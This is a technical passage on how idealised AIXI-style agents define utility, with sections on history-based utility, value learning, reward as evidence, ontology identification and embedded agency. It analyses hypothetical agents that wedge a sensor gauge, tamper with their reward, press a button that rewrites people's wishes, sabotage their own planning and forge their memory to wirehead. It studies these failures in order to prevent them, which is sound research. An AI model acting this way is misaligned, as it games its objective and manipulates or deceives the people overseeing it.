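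Calculating utility from only the most probable model can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose that moist soil has utility 1 and dry soil has utility 0. The soil is moist in a model with probability 0.6 and dry in a model with probability 0.4, and a free test would show which model is correct. If the agent predicts the test result with both models but scores each outcome with whichever model is then more probable, it avoids the test, because leaving the soil untested scores 1 and testing it scores 0.6 on average. Averaging utility over both models gives 0.6 in either case, which removes the incentive to avoid the test.

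AIXI already averages over all programs, which suggests defining utility on the programs themselves. We can replace the rewards from each program q that fits the observations with a number W(q, a), which depends on the program and on the whole sequence of actions, a:

value of a policy = Σ_q 2^(−length of q) W(q, a).

A deterministic program and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens, including events that the agent never observes. W can therefore give different values to the real garden and to the dust with a hidden computer simulating a garden, even though the agent observes the same things in both. A best policy exists if W is bounded and, for each program, the effect on W of changing only the actions after time t goes to zero as t grows.

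### Why a function of the history is enough

Dewey's utility depends on the history, while the others depend on hidden facts. But for an agent with a fixed prior, every world-based utility function has an equivalent that depends only on the history.

Let z_t stand for everything that has happened in the world up to step t, including which environment the agent is in, and let h_t be the agent's history up to that step. The prior gives the probability of z_t and the observations for any given actions. A policy chooses actions from the history alone, so the joint probability is a product of two parts:

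P^π(z_t, h_t) = [π(a_1) × … × π(a_t | h_(t−1))] × P(z_t, o_1 … o_t | a_1 … a_t).

Adding this up over all z_t gives the probability of the history. The bracket is the same in every term, so it cancels when we divide:

P(z_t | h_t) = P(z_t, o_1 … o_t | a_1 … a_t) / P(o_1 … o_t | a_1 … a_t).

The policy has disappeared. Once the history is known, the probability of each hidden state is the same whichever policy produced that history. We can therefore define a per-step utility as the expected wetness given the history,

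u(h_t) = Σ P(z_t | h_t) m_t, summed over all z_t.

Averaging u(h_t) over the histories that a policy produces gives the expected wetness at step t under that policy. Multiplying by the weights and adding up the steps gives

expected value of Σ_t w(t) m_t = expected value of Σ_t w(t) u(h_t)

for every policy. The same argument works for any bounded world-based utility, with its expectation given the complete history in place of u(h_t).

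For soil wetness, the equivalent is a weighted sum of per-step utilities, each between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 results on continuous utility functions therefore apply, and a best policy exists.

The equivalent function depends on the agent's prior. Suppose the agent gives the real garden a probability of 0.9 and the simulated one 0.1. No observation can change these probabilities, so u is 0.9 after a step of watering. If the agent is instead certain that it is in the simulated garden, u is 0 after every history, so no policy is better than any other. Different beliefs about the gardens therefore lead to different functions, though each function still gives a policy the same value in both gardens.

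A utility function is therefore not flawed just because it depends on observations. Both plant-tending agents calculate utility from their histories. The reward-maximising agent uses the gauge reading itself, while the other uses the wetness it infers from the reading, given everything it knows about how the reading came about.

This qualifies an argument in Soares (2015), *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, that most goals cannot be specified in terms of what an agent observes. His example is an agent rewarded only when its video input contains smiling faces. Such an agent would very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Soares is right about rewards based on single observations. A function of the complete history can do better, but anyone writing one for a realistic goal would have to build a model of the world into it, so his argument still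 holds in practice.

### When the model is wrong

The agent maximises estimated wetness, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose that in its model the gauge always matches the soil, even after wedging. Then u(h) equals the reading, and the agent values its policies exactly as the reward-maximising agent does. It expects a utility of 0.9 from watering, because it takes every reading of 0 as a sign of dry soil. It expects γ from wedging, so with γ = 0.95 it wedges the gauge. It then sees no point in watering, and if it doesn't water, it expects a utility of 0.95 when the true utility is 0.

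Some doubt about the model helps. Let p be the agent's probability for the wrong model and 1 − p its probability for the true one. Its estimates are

- water at every step: 0.9p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.1p
- wedge, then water: γ
- wedge, then do nothing: pγ

With γ = 0.95, the agent wedges the gauge if p is above 1/2, but it keeps watering afterwards unless p is exactly 1. Watering doesn't reduce utility in this example, so the agent does it just in case. If each step of watering reduced utility by 0.01, the agent would stop watering once p was above 0.99.

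Experience with the gauge will not correct the mistake. Both models predict a reading of 1 in 90% of the steps with watering and in every step after wedging, so p never changes. A camera pointed at the plant could distinguish the two models. Unlike the reward-maximising agent, an agent with the new utility may have a reason to install one, since learning that the soil is dry would change what it does.

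Errors in a model also matter more when an agent searches through many plans. If a thousand plans are each worth 0.9 and the model wrongly values one of them at 1, the agent will choose that one. Designers may not foresee which one. Soares cites a 2002 evolutionary search that Bird and Layzell ran to produce an oscillating circuit. The search instead found a way to use the circuit's tracks as a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

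### Learning the utility function

So far the designer has known what to value and needed only to locate it in the world. Dewey's second proposal is for designers who can't write down the right utility function but can say what would count as evidence for it. The agent has a pool of candidates U_1, U_2, … and a probability for each, which depends on the history. It maximises the expected value of

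Σ_i P(U_i | h) U_i(h).

The probabilities have to be those the agent will have at the end of the history h. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether its customer is at home or at work, and can find out for a small penalty. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and finding out subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged the result by its present probabilities, a delivery to either place would be worth 0.5, so finding out would only lower its score to 0.4. Finding out is worth 0.9 when the drone uses the probabilities it will have afterwards.

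The weighted sum over the pool depends only on h, so it is a single utility function of the history. As *Value learners and wireheading* points out, the pool therefore adds no agents that Dewey's first proposal did not already include. The pool is a way of writing the function, and its success depends on the rule that turns histories into probabilities.

That rule can give the agent a reason to manipulate people. Suppose people want a difficult goal with probability 0.9 and an easy one with probability 0.1. The agent can achieve 0.5 on the difficult goal or 1 on the easy one, and it scores 0 on the goal it doesn't pursue. If it asks and gets an honest answer, its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Suppose the agent also has a button that rewrites people's brains so that they ask for the easy goal. If the agent must treat whatever people say as conclusive, pressing the button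 has an expected utility of 1. But if the agent must account for what caused the answer, an answer produced by the button is no evidence of what people want. After pressing it, the agent would do best to pursue the difficult goal, for an expected utility of 0.45, which is worse than asking.

Under the second rule, no action changes the expected probability of any candidate. The agent can expect to learn something, but it can't choose what it will learn. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines how to stop an agent from manipulating the process that selects its values. It concludes that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but that nobody yet knows how to build general agents of this kind.

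Approximations create further difficulties. An agent that looks only N steps ahead would like its next self to look N − 1 steps ahead, so that both consider the same future steps. This inconsistency, the same one the moving window causes, gives the agent a reason to sabotage its own planning. To prevent manipulation, *Value learners and wireheading* suggests that the agent predict changes in its utility function with a deliberately simplified model in which its actions don't affect those changes. Such an agent would expect to gain nothing from the button, but it might know that the model it plans with is false.

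### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tries to keep the convenience of rewards while making the agent care about the world. A person with a utility function u observes the state s of the world and gives the reward u(s). The state includes the agent's sensors, so tampering may change the reward before it reaches the agent. The agent treats the reward r it receives as evidence about u.

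Let B stand for the agent's beliefs about states and the rewards it will receive, and let C stand for its beliefs about the person's utility function. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s), summed over s, r and u.

By itself this changes nothing, because the agent updates C as though nobody had altered the reward. After receiving r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions for which u(s) = r. The average of u(s) over those functions is r, so V(a) is the expected reward. The agent would therefore treat a reading of 1 over dry soil as proof that the person wanted dry soil.

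Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one.

| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u_2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward at 1, only u_2 remains possible, so it values this plan at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent loses the game and tampers with its reward.

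The remedy is a restriction on its actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that might follow, the rewards it expects to receive have the same probabilities as the rewards it expects the person to give:

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

Fixing the reward at 1 in the lost position fails this test, because the agent is certain to receive 1 but gives only a probability of 1/3 to the person's wanting to give it. For actions that pass, the average of the updated beliefs about u equals the original beliefs, since Σ_r C(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u). This is closely related to a principle of Armstrong's. The value of a permitted action becomes

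V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over s and u.

The received reward no longer appears. Losing is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter say that two kinds of tampering pass the test in this example: fixing the reward at 0 and exchanging 1 with −1. But by their definition, both pass only in the neutral position. In the lost position, the person never gives 0, and the exchange makes a reward of 1 twice as likely as it should be. This discrepancy doesn't change the agent's choice.

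They also tried the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, 7 reward levels and 10 possible utility functions. The reward-maximising agent always tampered with its reward. The restricted agent formed its beliefs about u from two states known to be free of tampering. Under most settings, the test then permitted only untampered states.

The result covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer histories as an open question. The restriction may also be too strict, because it applies to every state with nonzero probability. An agent with a broad prior will usually assign some tiny probability to an ordinary action ending with a faulty sensor, so there may be no action that satisfies the restriction. Everitt and Hutter ask whether it would be enough for the restriction to hold on average.

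More basically, a utility function on states of the world can itself favour tampering. Since the state includes the sensors, one candidate for u is "the reward that the agent receives". This candidate fits every reward, whether or not the agent tampered to get it, so no evidence can rule it out. The agent avoids this problem only if it gives the candidate a small enough prior probability.

### Finding the goal in the model

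A world-based utility function has to refer to something in the agent's model, but the designer usually has to write the function before the agent has learnt the model. Soares calls this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of basic things a model contains. His example is the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output observations, and no general rule picks out the carbon atoms in an arbitrary program.

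*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. The designer may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or may know this but not know how the agent's model represents it. The second kind could cause trouble long before the agent discovers any new physics, if the agent merely switches to a more efficient way of representing diamond.

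Kim and Lee's 2026 agent is an extreme case because it has no model of the environment in which a designer could look for diamond or soil. Someone would have to estimate wetness separately and use the estimates in place of the rewards that the agent forecasts.

A designer could avoid the problem of representation by allowing only hypotheses in a known format. Arbital describes a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, so that it can count the carbon bonds in each. But our universe obeys quantum mechanics. The simplest hypothesis of this kind that fits the evidence may describe an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the computer and give no value to the diamonds we know.

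Allowing quantum hypotheses but giving them all the same utility would not help. Even if they had 99.9% of the probability, they would add the same amount to the value of every plan, so the agent would choose between plans based only on the hypotheses that make up the other 0.1%.

Hibbard replies that designers need only some knowledge of the world. If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly, and if they know nothing about it, a model-based utility is impossible. Designers have partial knowledge of the physical world, so they can describe a person by name, address and photographs, and the agent can look for a matching part of its model. Hibbard adds that total ignorance would rule out the alternatives too, since knowing that a reward signal correctly indicates what to do is already significant knowledge.

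This reply is convincing for familiar objects, but it depends largely on the matching procedure, which Hibbard assumes. In one of his examples, the description "the variable that is not observed" works because the learnt model has exactly one such variable. It would fail if the model had none or several. A description can also match the wrong thing. "The quantity that determines the gauge reading" might match the wetness of the soil or the position of the needle, and if it matched the needle, the agent would again wedge the gauge.

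The match may also have to change as the agent learns. An agent that wants diamond and discovers nuclear physics should presumably conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. It must then decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts. Soares cites de Blanc (2011) as a preliminary examination of how to translate goals between ontologies, and considers the problem open. Arbital likewise reports no known candidate formula. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them in its new model.

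Giving the agent the reasons for its goal might help. If people want diamond because it is hard, the agent can look for whatever is hard in its new model and check whether two more neutrons affect hardness. But this works only for goals that serve other goals. The agent would still need another way to translate the most basic goals, which have no further reasons behind them.

### Agents inside the world

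Every proposal so far keeps the dualistic assumption that the agent stands outside its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. A real agent has no well-defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than its environment, and is made of the same kind of parts.

In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent can take one prize from a box, or work out how to crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and if the agent's hardware gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes. Two machines could follow the same policy, but one might calculate efficiently and get ten prizes while the other overheats and gets none. The value V^π depends only on the policy, so it is the same for both machines.

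The proof of equivalence above also fails in this example, because it requires the policy to affect the world only through the actions. If heat from the calculation also affects the world, the probability of what happens depends on how the agent computes its policy, and the policy no longer cancels.

The agent's size causes a second problem. Suppose it considers only programs that run for at most a million operations between observations. Checking them all takes the agent far more than a million operations, so the world containing the agent must run for longer than any of the agent's hypotheses allows. The agent therefore assigns the true world a probability of zero from the start. Updating by Bayes' rule cannot correct this, and the guarantees that AIXI will learn to predict its observations no longer apply.

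Even how to compare actions becomes unclear, because an agent that is part of its own model may be able to predict its own choice. If it is certain that it will take a five-dollar note, then taking a ten-dollar note instead has probability 0, and the expected utility of taking the ten, calculated as usual by conditioning on that action, is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons by proof and takes the five because it can prove that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. This conditional is true only because the agent never takes the ten.

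For the plant-tending agent, the most direct threat is to its memory. It left the gauge alone because its history would record the wedging. But a real agent stores its history in a physical device, and may be able to alter it. Suppose the agent plans to maximise the estimates of wetness that it will later calculate from that record. It can then raise those estimates by wedging the gauge and replacing "wedge" with "water" in its memory. This is wireheading through the memory instead of the gauge. An agent that judges the plan by its present forecast of the soil gains nothing from the forgery, because it expects the soil to be dry. Replacing W with u(h) is therefore safe only if h is what really happened, not just what the agent's memory contains.

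In a related result, Hibbard proves that an agent able to rewrite itself never changes its utility function if the discounting is geometric and the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. This is because the agent judges every change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, but an agent inside the world cannot rely on that assumption.

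Fallenstein and colleagues' work on agents that can model others like themselves solves part of the problem of size, but those agents still have separate inputs and outputs. This separation may be accurate enough for a simple gardening machine, since its processor's heat hardly affects the soil and it cannot reach its own memory. The separation is least accurate for an agent that can understand and alter its own hardware.
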